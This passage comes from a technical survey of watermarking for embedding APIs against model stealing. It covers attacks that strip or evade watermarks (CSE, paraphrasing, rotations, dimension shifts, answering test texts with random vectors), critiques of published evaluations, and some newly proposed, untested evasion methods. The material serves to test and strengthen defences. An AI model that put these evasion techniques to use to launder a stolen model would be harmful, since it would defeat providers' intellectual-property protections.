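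Region-based marks may offer a compromise. The mark is constant within a region, so the copy can learn it, but an addition that changes a text's meaning should often move the text into another region and change or remove its mark. Marked texts would then no longer form unusually tight groups. Fei and colleagues didn't test the attack on these schemes, so this is a prediction. WET avoids the problem differently. It marks every vector, so the stealer has no clean ones to keep.

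### What each strategy presupposes

| Strategy | What must be true of the watermark | What the stealer needs besides the vectors | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or rounding | It is more fragile than the text's meaning | Nothing | 1 |
| CSE | Marked vectors share a few directions | A public embedding model | 1 |
| Paraphrasing | Particular words trigger it, and rewording often changes them | A paraphrasing or translation model | Up to 5 in the tests |
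| ESSA | Adding a secret word has a recognisable effect | Candidate words to add | At least 2 |
| Semantic Perturbation Attack | Only some vectors carry it, and it stays constant when the meaning changes | A small embedding model and a collection of general text | 11 in the tests |

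## Altering the copy or its answers to defeat the check

A stealer who has trained a copy on watermarked vectors can still try to defeat the check, because they control the copy and everything it returns. They can alter the returned vectors without making extra queries to the provider's API, and this can leave customers' search results unchanged.

### Moving every vector in the same way

A service can apply the same change to all its vectors without affecting how they compare with one another. The simplest such change is a dimension shift, which moves the last number of every vector to the front, as in the attack on GuardEmb's verifier. Suppose the provider's stored target is (0, 0, 1) and a copy returns the vectors below.

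| | As the copy computes them | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Text with trigger words | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) |
| Ordinary text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Cosine similarity between the two texts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trigger text's similarity to the stored target | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary text's similarity to the stored target | 0 | 0.8 |

A customer comparing the two texts gets 0.8 with or without the shift. The provider expects the trigger text to be closer to the target, but after the shift the ordinary text is closer.

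Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, analyse a wider family of changes. A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ for which $\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R}$ is the identity matrix, the one that leaves vectors unchanged. For any two vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$,

$$(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{p})\cdot(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{q}) = \mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}$$

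Lengths stay the same too, and so do all cosine similarities and distances. The same calculation covers any reordering of the entries.

Their example is a 180-degree rotation, which changes the sign of every number and so reverses the difference that EmbMarker measures. A random rotation would work better for a stealer, because changing only the signs leaves the two groups of test texts as far apart as before, and the provider would see a strong difference in the wrong direction.

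Zhang and colleagues also count scaling as a threat. But EmbMarker and WET both use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so doubling every vector wouldn't affect either check. Translation, which adds the same vector to every answer, preserves distances but not angles, so customers who rank by cosine similarity could get different results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four text datasets, these transformations lowered classification accuracy by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

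Like the 90-degree turn in the earlier toy example, these changes work for a rival service, but they work for a copy that searches an existing index only if the stealer also transforms the stored vectors.

### Asking the service for the target

Peng and colleagues reply with a modified version of EmbMarker. The provider picks a secret text and uses its own model's vector for that text as the target. During the check, the provider sends the same text to the suspect service and compares the test texts' vectors with the one it returns. In the example above, the service would return the shifted target, (1, 0, 0). The trigger text's similarity to it is 0.6 and the ordinary text's is 0, the same as before the shift.

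Let $A$ be any transformation that preserves the similarity of every pair of vectors. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the copy's own vector for test text $i$ and $\mathbf{e}'_t$ is its vector for the target text, then

$$\cos\left(A(\mathbf{e}_i), A(\mathbf{e}'_t)\right) = \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}'_t)$$

EmbMarker computes its difference and p-value only from these similarities and the matching distances, so $A$ can't change the result. The provider doesn't need to know which transformation the stealer chose, or whether there was one. The proof assumes that the service applies the same transformation to all the compared answers. A service that used a new rotation for every request would violate this assumption, but it would be useless for search. The proof doesn't cover translation, which changes cosine similarities.

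The table compares the original check on an unaltered copy with the modified check under a dimension shift. Each figure is the difference in cosine similarity between trigger texts and ordinary texts, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Original check, no shift | Modified check, with shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.07 | 2.50 |
| MIND | 4.64 | 4.12 |
| AG News | 12.85 | 8.59 |
| Enron | 6.17 | 4.96 |

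The p-values stayed below 0.00001 on all four datasets. The proof rules out the shift itself as the cause of the smaller differences. They probably arose because the copy reproduces the target text's vector imperfectly, so the provider is comparing against an inaccurate vector. If so, it would make sense to choose a target text that copies are likely to embed well.

### Why WET depends on the order of the numbers

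WET's check applies the inverse of its secret matrix to the suspect service's vectors, so each entry of the recovered vector is a weighted sum of entries in particular positions. If the stealer reorders the entries, the weights apply to the wrong numbers.

*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* tests two separate changes to the vectors: shifting the numbers by 100 places, and keeping only the first 1,024 of 1,536. After the shift, WET's p-values were above 0.72 on all four datasets. After the cut, the provider couldn't run WET's check because the matrix no longer fitted the vectors. WARDEN, ESpeW and GeoMark survived both changes, with p-values below 0.001. *RegionMarker* explains that schemes of this kind can use a text's vector as the target and request it again from the suspect service.

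Cutting numbers from an embedding doesn't preserve similarities exactly, so Peng and colleagues' proof doesn't apply. In the three-number example, dropping the last number would reduce the target to zeros. When an embedding has 1,536 numbers, the watermark is normally spread across many of them, so most of it survives a cut. GeoMark's difference fell from 3.26 to 2.71 points on SST2 and from 9.24 to 7.41 on MIND.

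The provider may be able to fix WET's failure under a dimension shift. Each row of WET's secret matrix is the row above moved by one place, so shifting the output has the same effect as shifting the input, and the reverse matrix should recover a shifted version of the original vector. The provider could then try all 1,536 possible shifts and look for a match. This fix is inferred from the algebra, and it wouldn't work against a random reordering, which has far too many possibilities to try.

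*From Essence to Defense* gives the provider more help. Its stealer compresses the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. The provider then uses texts outside the test set to fit a matrix that maps the service's shorter vectors to the provider's marked ones. Even so, WET's p-values were above 0.08 on three datasets and below 0.02 on MIND, while EmbMarker's were below 10⁻⁹ on all four.

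On three datasets, EmbMarker's p-values were lower after the attack than without one, meaning the evidence of copying was stronger. The realignment step, which fits the suspected service's vectors to marked vectors, may have put some of the watermark back. It could also add the watermark to an innocent service's vectors, and the main results include no unmarked copy that went through the same realignment. A provider could reduce this risk by fitting to its unmarked vectors instead.

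Realignment is a worse problem for WET because WET's watermark is itself a linear transformation. If the provider may fit any matrix before the check, it can probably map an honest rival's vectors onto WET-marked vectors about as well as onto clean ones. A match would then be weak evidence that a model's vectors carry the secret key's watermark.

*Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies both kinds of check to the same copy. Its scheme protects models that place images and captions in one vector space. One check tests whether chosen images and captions that don't belong together are unusually similar, and the other applies the inverse of a secret matrix. After a dimension shift, the first check measured the same difference as before, 11.60 points, but the second stopped working.

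Zhang and colleagues propose using the shape of the whole embedding space as evidence instead of a watermark. The provider sends the same 5,000 texts to the suspect service and to its own model, then finds the rotation, scaling and translation that bring the two sets of vectors closest together. It compares the remaining distance with the distances to three other models. On unaltered copies, the p-values were between 0.00003 and 0.001.

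This could catch a copy trained on unmarked vectors, but the comparison seems biased. As the formulas are written, the provider fits the alignment to its own model and reuses it for the other three, which would make almost any suspect look closer to the provider's model. A fairer test would fit a new alignment for each model and include suspect models known not to be copies.

### Changing the copy itself

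A stealer might train a smaller copy, hoping it would learn the useful part of the vectors and miss the watermark. EmbMarker's watermark survived in all three sizes of BERT that Peng and colleagues tried, though its strength varied. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Dataset | 29 million weights | 108 million weights | 333 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.69 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
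| MIND | 3.92 | 4.64 | 4.25 |
| AG News | 10.65 | 12.85 | 11.43 |
| Enron | 2.35 | 6.17 | 2.93 |

The medium-sized copy had the strongest watermark on every dataset, perhaps because the training settings suited it best. *WET* reports perfect separation between right and wrong keys for the same three sizes. These results cover only one family of models, and a stealer today could start from a much larger and newer model.

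Training the copy less effectively weakens the mark. Peng and colleagues varied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SST2, a dropout rate of 0.4 reduced the difference used in the check from 4.07 to 0.87 points, though the p-value was still below 0.0003. At higher rates, the copy no longer learned the provider's vectors well enough to be of much commercial use to the stealer.

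Wang and Cheng tested GuardEmb against a stealer who distils the finished 12-layer copy into a second model with six layers. The second model learned to match the first one's vectors and its answers on a classification task. GuardEmb's detector then caught 67% of the trigger texts on SST2, 99.7% on MIND, 97% on AG News and 62% on Enron. Only the Enron rate was clearly lower than for the 12-layer copy, which had 76%. The mark's survival is expected, because a model that learns to match marked vectors should inherit the mark whether they come from the API or from a copy.

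They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the copy's weights. The table gives the share of trigger texts that the detector caught.

| Learning rate | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 58% | 71% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 70% | 91% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 73% | 91% | 98% | 32% |
| 0.0002 | 77% | 91% | 99% | 85% |
| 0.0005 | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

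Wang and Cheng conclude that the copy doesn't forget the watermark as the learning rate rises. This holds on SST2, but not at the highest rate on the other three datasets. They suggest that this rate was too high for the copy to train properly. On Enron, the two lowest rates also failed to produce a close copy. If the copies didn't train properly, the zeros don't represent successful thefts, but the results don't include the copies' accuracy on ordinary tasks, which would show whether a stealer could still use them.

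The experiment responded to earlier work showing that fine-tuning with a high learning rate can remove a watermark. But Wang and Cheng changed the learning rate for the initial training, when the copy learns both the provider's vectors and the watermark. Their results don't show whether the watermark would survive if a stealer instead trained a good copy at a normal rate and then continued training it on other data.

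### When the service recognises the test

A service can learn to recognise EmbMarker's test texts, which are lists of four unrelated words. *From Essence to Defense* trains a BERT classifier to spot test texts and has the service answer them with randomly chosen vectors. The check then failed for EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW on all four datasets, with every p-value above 0.08. Asking the service to embed the target text doesn't help if its answers to the other test texts are random.

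The paper's own scheme, SemMark, uses ordinary texts, and its p-values stayed below 10⁻¹⁰. On Enron, however, its difference fell from 5.95 points to 0.13, which suggests that the service replaced many of the answers there too. WET also passed at the paper's threshold of 0.05, but its p-value on Enron was only "below 0.02", too high for the stricter threshold of 0.005.

A provider using EmbMarker could write natural sentences that each contain several trigger words. Sentences with one trigger would be easier to find but would give a signal about a quarter as strong, so the provider would need roughly 16 times as many texts for the same confidence. A stealer who filters aggressively would also harm honest customers, since product tags and search keywords can look like lists of unrelated words. These are inferences, because the experiment tested EmbMarker only with the standard lists.

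### When the service limits access

A service could accept only approved customers, cap their queries or close accounts with unusual activity. These limits matter less for checks that need fewer texts, so they affect WET the least, since it may need only one.

GuardEmb has more trouble with small samples because few ordinary texts contain a trigger, and a sample of 100 texts is too small to support an accusation. Wang and Cheng report that GuardEmb found every trigger text in a sample of that size from Enron, but the scores they give imply that there were only two and that the detector also wrongly flagged three other texts. On MIND, it found one of two.

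If the suspect service refuses the provider as a customer, the provider might get vectors from an existing customer. A check based on ordinary texts could work on that customer's stored vectors. EmbMarker's modified check would also need the service's vector for the target text, so the customer would have to send at least one new query.

A service that returns only search results gives the provider no vectors to check, but the provider may still be able to test it if customers can upload their own documents. The provider could upload trigger texts and ordinary texts, then search for the target text. If the service runs on a marked copy, the trigger texts should tend to rank higher. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the order of the scores, so a complete ranking would be enough to calculate EmbMarker's p-value. This is also an inference, and the method wouldn't work on a search page with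 a fixed collection, where the provider can't choose the documents.

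## Writing a threat model and testing a protection claim

A provider that advertises a watermark as protection should be able to say which stealers it protects against. Peng and colleagues' threat model is a few sentences long, and most of the attacks in the last two sections exploit something it doesn't specify. Writing the threat model by filling in a form makes such gaps easier to see.

### A form to fill in

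Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates model stealing specify the attacker's data, what the attacker knows about the original model's architecture, any pre-trained models used, what the service returns, and how many queries the attacker can send. The query count should include queries used to choose the best version of the copy. They based these recommendations on work on image classifiers but expect them to apply elsewhere. The form below adds what matters for a watermarked embedding API.

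| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Objective | What the copy is for, and whether its vectors must match the provider's |
| Knowledge of the model | Backbone, training data, and the public model the copy starts from |
| Knowledge of the watermark | None, a suspicion, the method or the key, plus any unmarked vectors the stealer holds |
| Texts | Source, subject, language, length and number |
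| Query budget | Money, vectors per text and number of accounts |
| Computing budget | Processor hours |
| Permitted alterations | Changes to the collected vectors, the copy and its answers |
| Provider's access | Who can query the suspect service, how often, and what it returns |
| Success for the stealer | Lowest acceptable quality on a named task, with the check failing |
| Success for the provider | Threshold for an accusation, and highest acceptable rate of false alarms |

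Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is the most queries the attacker could send. A provider should test its protection against the full budget, because an attacker can use all of it.

### Two stealers and one provider

Suppose a company called Tern sells vectors of 1,536 numbers for $0.10 per million tokens, mostly for document search. It watermarks some of the vectors with a published scheme and a secret key. Tern is worried about a cheap reseller and a well-funded company that has read the scheme's paper.

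| Field | Cheap reseller | Well-funded stealer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Sell vectors to new customers at half Tern's price | Sell a rival service of nearly the same quality to new customers |
| Knowledge of the model | Tern's public documentation; starts from BERT-large | Has guessed the backbone and starts from the same public weights |
| Knowledge of the watermark | Suspects one | Has the method and code, but no key and no unmarked vectors |
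| Texts | 5 million English web passages, averaging 74 tokens | 10 million passages of the same length, on many subjects |
| Query budget | $50, one vector per text, one account | $2,000, up to 11 vectors per text, several accounts |
| Computing budget | 300 processor hours | 20,000 processor hours |
| Permitted alterations | Rounding, reordering or cutting vectors | Any change that leaves the service good enough to sell |
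| Provider's access | Anyone can buy vectors | Approved customers only, 1,000 queries a month each |
| Success for the stealer | 80% of Tern's search score, and no accusation | 90% of Tern's search score, and no accusation |
| Success for the provider | p-value below 0.001; at most 1 in 1,000 innocent services flagged | The same |

The reseller pays $37 for vectors and about $220 for processor time, at the rent Tamber and colleagues paid. That is enough processor time to train one copy like their larger ones. The well-funded stealer could train about 75 such copies. It would pay about $1,550 in total to send every text with ten extended versions, each twice as long as the original.

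The fields also constrain one another. For example, a reseller that wanted to serve Tern's existing customers from their stored vectors couldn't reorder the numbers in each vector.

Knowing the method also lets the well-funded stealer practice. It can run the published scheme on an open embedding model with its own key, attack the result, and run the provider's check itself. It can then adjust the attack until the check fails, without querying Tern.

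### Tests that follow from the form

An attack $a$ succeeds if it meets three conditions at once:

$$Q(a) \ge Q_{\min}, \qquad p(a) \ge \alpha, \qquad C(a) \le B$$

$Q(a)$ is the copy's search score as a share of the original's, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest share the stealer would accept. $p(a)$ is the p-value from the provider's check, and $\alpha$ is the threshold for an accusation. $C(a)$ is the cost of the attack, and $B$ is the stealer's budget. If an attack defeats the check but leaves a copy nobody would buy, the watermark has still worked.

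For Tern, the completed form leads to these tests:

- Train copies without any attack, using small and large copy datasets drawn from different sources than the texts Tern used to set up its watermark.
- Round, reorder, rotate and cut the vectors, as the reseller might.
- Run each published removal attack at several strengths, up to the point where the copy becomes too poor to sell.
- Give someone the code and the well-funded stealer's budget, and have them design an attack against this particular scheme.
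- Combine attacks, for example by cleaning the collected vectors and then rotating the copy's answers.
- Repeat the check within the suspect service's limits, which here means 1,000 queries.
- Put copies trained on unmarked vectors through all of the same treatments.

If the watermark passes every test except the designed attack and the combinations, Tern can claim protection against the reseller but not against the well-funded company. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that attacks that assume a well-informed attacker may be less realistic but are more useful for estimating the worst case when testing a defence.

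### GeoMark's comparison of four schemes

*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* has the broadest recent comparison, covering WARDEN, ESpeW, WET and its own scheme, GeoMark. The provider's model was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and the copies were BERT models. The researchers trained three copies for each setting and counted an average p-value below 0.05 as successful protection.

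The CSE attack removed 50 directions. The paraphrasing attack generated five rewordings of each text with either the translation model NLLB or GPT-4o-mini, and dropped those whose cosine similarity to the original was below 80%. The table shows where each check failed on SST2, Enron, AG News and MIND.

| Attack | WARDEN | ESpeW | WET | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
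| CSE | Failed on MIND | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Paraphrasing, NLLB | Passed | Failed on SST2 | Passed | Passed |
| Paraphrasing, GPT-4o-mini | Failed on SST2 | Failed on SST2 | Passed | Passed |
| Shift by 100 places | Passed | Passed | Failed on all four | Passed |
| Cut to 1,024 numbers | Passed | Passed | Could not run | Passed |

GeoMark passed all 20 tests under attack. WARDEN and ESpeW each failed two, and WET failed eight. This is good evidence that the older schemes have different weaknesses, and that a provider shouldn't choose one after testing it against a single attack.

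The ranking depends partly on the threshold. At Tern's threshold of 0.001, WARDEN would still fail two tests, but ESpeW could fail up to six, because four of its passes have p-values reported only as below 0.02, 0.01 or 0.002. GeoMark could fail one, because its p-value on SST2 after rewording with NLLB was reported as below 0.002.

GeoMark's developers ran the comparison themselves, and some of their choices may favour their scheme. They tried five strengths for GeoMark's watermark and kept the one that worked well across the datasets, but ran the other schemes at their default settings. GeoMark also marks more texts, so a copy is trained on more examples of its mark. Its five neighbourhoods each cover 4% of texts, or up to 20% in total, while Fei and colleagues' counts imply that a list of 20 trigger words marks between 3% and 13% of texts in the same four collections.

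This coverage could be much lower with a real stealer. GeoMark sets the size of each neighbourhood from a collection of texts, and the GeoMark paper doesn't specify whether the stealer's texts came from the same collection. If they did, the stealer was certain to send enough texts inside the neighbourhoods. Someone copying the model with medical papers might send hardly any. Coverage matters because CSE defeated the check on Enron when each neighbourhood covered 0.5% of texts, but not at 2%. Wang and Cheng's tests of GuardEmb avoided this problem by giving the stealer a separate collection.

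### Conflicting results on WARDEN

In the GeoMark comparison, CSE defeated WARDEN only on MIND, but Fei and colleagues found that it did so on all four datasets. Two other papers report results for the same attack on WARDEN, which help narrow down why the findings differ.

| | Fei and colleagues | GeoMark paper | Wang and colleagues | *RegionMarker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts per dataset | 5,000 | Apparently the full sets | 31,716 to 120,000 | Apparently the full set |
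| WARDEN's secret targets | Not reported | "Default settings" | 5 | 2 |
| Directions CSE removed | Not reported | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Threshold | None stated | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| p-value on SST2 after CSE | About 0.1 | Below 0.0001 | Above 0.08 | Below 0.02 |
| Outcome | Failed on all four | Failed on MIND | Failed on all four | Passed on SST2 |

Different thresholds don't explain the conflict between the first two papers, because each paper's results would be judged the same way at any of these thresholds. Fei and colleagues' p-values are about 0.1, too high to pass, while the GeoMark paper's three passing results all have p-values below 0.0001. The threshold matters only for *RegionMarker*, whose result passes at 0.05 but might not at 0.005.

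Three of the papers removed 50 directions from vectors of the same OpenAI model and still got very different p-values on SST2, so the strength of CSE can't be the whole explanation either. The differences must come largely from how the researchers set up WARDEN or trained the copies. Even before any attack, WARDEN's p-value on SST2 was below 10⁻¹⁰ in the GeoMark paper but only "below 10⁻⁴" in *RegionMarker*.

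Sample size is a likely cause in Fei and colleagues' case. Their counts imply that about 152 of the 5,000 MIND texts were marked, while the full collection would contain nearly 3,000 marked texts. If WARDEN had five targets, each would have about 30 examples in the small sample and 600 in the full one. A faint mark that remained after CSE would be much harder to learn from 30 examples. However, Fei and colleagues did compensate for the smaller samples by training on them for 10 to 75 passes instead of three, and the copies learned WARDEN's mark well when there was no attack.

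They chose small samples because of the API's cost. But CSE needs only one query per text, so they could have tested it on all four full collections for less than $10 at current prices.

Wang and colleagues used the full collections and found that WARDEN failed everywhere, so sample size can't explain every failure. They also gave each of WARDEN's five targets its own 20 trigger words, whereas Shetty and colleagues split one list among the targets. On AG News, about 13% of texts contain one of 20 trigger words, so roughly half would contain one of 100. Marking so many texts may have made the watermark hard to learn, since WARDEN failed Wang and colleagues' check on AG News even without an attack.

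CSE defeated WARDEN on MIND in all three papers that report a result there, so a provider shouldn't rely on WARDEN against this attack. It is still unclear whether a well-configured WARDEN can withstand CSE on the other datasets. To settle this, someone could run the same code with two and five targets, on 5,000 texts and on the full collections, changing one setting at a time.

ESpeW's results under paraphrasing conflict too. It failed on SST2 in the GeoMark paper and in *RegionMarker*. But Wang and colleagues, who designed ESpeW, reported a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each of ten runs on the same dataset. They used three rewordings per text and kept only those whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 90% or 95%. Such close rewordings probably keep most of the original words, including the triggers.

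The other two papers set the limit at 80%, which hardly filters anything with text-embedding-ada-002. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, ordinary texts had an average similarity of 83% to the target text. They ran their own paraphrasing test on a different model, NV-Embed-v2, where 80% may mean something quite different. A paraphrasing test should therefore report both the similarity limit and how many trigger words remain after paraphrasing.

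### Attacks designed against the scheme

According to Oliynyk and colleagues, researchers who study inputs crafted to fool classifiers now routinely test defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The attacks in the GeoMark comparison were all developed against earlier schemes or apply to embeddings in general, so none of them was designed against GeoMark.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack against ESpeW, which copies some of the target vector's numbers into each marked vector. At each position, the attacker finds the most common number across all the vectors and sets numbers close to it to zero. The check kept working until the attacker zeroed such a wide range that the vectors' cosine similarity to clean ones fell to 65%. At that point the p-value was 0.0011, just above their threshold of 0.001.

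A stealer who knows the method could probably do better by using the same statistics to find marked vectors instead of erasing numbers from all of them. Taking the most frequent number at each position gives an estimate of the target vector. A marked vector with 1,536 entries contains 307 of the target's numbers, all scaled by the same factor. In an unmarked vector, only about five entries would match the target to within 1% by chance, if the entries follow a bell curve. The stealer could count the matches and discard every vector with too many.

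Wang and colleagues argue that ESpeW's marked vectors are hard to identify even if the target leaks, because their cosine similarities to it overlap with those of ordinary vectors. An attacker can avoid that overlap by counting how many entries in each vector match the target's. This attack is only a calculation from ESpeW's formula, and it would work less well if the attacker's estimate of the target were inaccurate. But it needs no extra queries and could run on a laptop, so a provider should try it before adopting ESpeW.

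An obvious way to adapt the attack to GeoMark is to have CSE remove more directions. In one setting on Enron, the 50 directions that CSE removed could be combined into a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.958 to the secret target, and the check still worked. The attack had found most of the target, and removing more directions might capture the rest. Wang and colleagues tried removing up to 1,000 on ESpeW, but the GeoMark paper reports results only for 50.

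A stealer could also exploit the edges of GeoMark's neighbourhoods, where the mark switches on abruptly. Two texts with nearly the same meaning can fall on opposite sides of an edge, so that only one of their vectors is shifted towards the target. The stealer could edit texts one word at a time, use a public model to predict how far each edit should move the vector, and collect the edits that moved it much further. If those movements shared a direction, that direction would probably be related to the target. Nobody has tested this attack either, and it might need many queries, but the well-funded stealer has the budget to try it.

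### How many unmarked copies to test

The GeoMark paper tests its check on three unmarked copies for each of four datasets. Even if none of the 12 copies raised a false alarm, that would be weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $f$ and the copies are independent, the chance of no alarms among $n$ copies is $(1-f)^n$. For 12 copies, that chance is above 5% for any rate up to 22%.

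Tern would need to test about 300 unmarked copies without an alarm to show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Small copies trained on 100,000 texts cost about $4 each in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, so 300 would cost roughly $1,200.

Wang and colleagues ran 100,000 tests on unmarked models to choose thresholds for the difference in cosine similarity between trigger texts and ordinary texts. They concluded that a difference above 1.09 percentage points should occur by chance in 1 test in 100,000. That estimate is very uncertain, however, because an event that rare should happen only about once in 100,000 tests.

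Their other results suggest that this threshold doesn't transfer to other settings. Unmarked copies on AG News had an average difference of 1.11 points without any attack. When the stealer first applied CSE to the unmarked vectors, the averages were 2.49 points on SST2 and 3.43 on MIND. A provider using the 1.09 threshold would accuse the builders of many of these copies, even though none contained its watermark.

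This affects their test of continued training, in which the stealer trains the finished copy further on Enron's texts without labels. ESpeW's p-value rose to 0.00027 after 10 passes through the texts, 0.08 after 50 and 0.34 after 100. Wang and colleagues argue that the p-value becomes unreliable after such training. They count the watermark as detected even after 100 passes because the difference, 3.60 points, is above their threshold. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare it with unmarked copies trained for the same 100 passes. Without that comparison, the evidence shows only that ESpeW remains detectable after a moderate amount of further training.

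### Old models, easy tasks and missing costs

The papers on EmbMarker, WARDEN, ESpeW, RegionMarker and GeoMark all rely mainly on text-embedding-ada-002 and BERT copies. OpenAI has since released text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, which the GeoMark paper mentions but doesn't test. The choice of model could affect the results, because ada-002 places all texts unusually close together. Attacks such as CSE and the Semantic Perturbation Attack look for unexpected similarity, which might be easier to find in a model whose unrelated texts are further apart.

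A few tests cover newer models. Wang and colleagues applied ESpeW to two open models that led public rankings at the time, Stella (1,024 numbers per vector) and NV-Embed-v2 (4,096). With ESpeW's usual settings on Enron, the p-values after CSE were below 10⁻⁹ for both. This is encouraging for ESpeW, but apart from the paraphrasing test on NV-Embed-v2, it covers only one dataset and one attack. The tests also don't cover stealers who start from a recent language model instead of BERT. Oliynyk and colleagues found similarly narrow testing in work on image classifiers, where 38 of 47 papers used CIFAR10 and few tried more complex datasets.

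The standard tests also measure classification instead of search, which can be misleading, as the GeoMark comparison shows. After CSE, accuracy on Enron rose by about one percentage point for all four schemes, while on SST2 it fell by between four and seven. A stealer planning to sell search would want to know how CSE affects nDCG@10 before using it, and a provider would want to know the same to judge how serious the threat is.

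Search tests should cover several subjects, because a copy can do well on one and badly on another. The provider should run them on its own marked vectors, to measure the harm to customers, and on the stealer's copy after each attack.

Watermarking papers also rarely report what the attacks they test would cost, although a stealer could spend the same money on more texts. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their attack adds to the stealer's costs, but they don't say by how much. Comparing attacks at equal total cost would be more informative than comparing them on the same texts.

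Protection also adds to the provider's processing time. Wang and colleagues found that ESpeW's standard method of choosing which entries to replace adds 16% to Stella's processing time and 27% to NV-Embed-v2's. Choosing them at random adds less than 1% but changes the vectors slightly more. GeoMark adds an average of 0.017 milliseconds per query.

Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend publishing code and negative results, and testing attacks on real services where ethical. For watermarks, the most useful negative result would be the point at which a scheme stops working, such as the coverage at which CSE defeats GeoMark. A provider could then judge how close the texts sent by its customers and by a stealer might come to that point.
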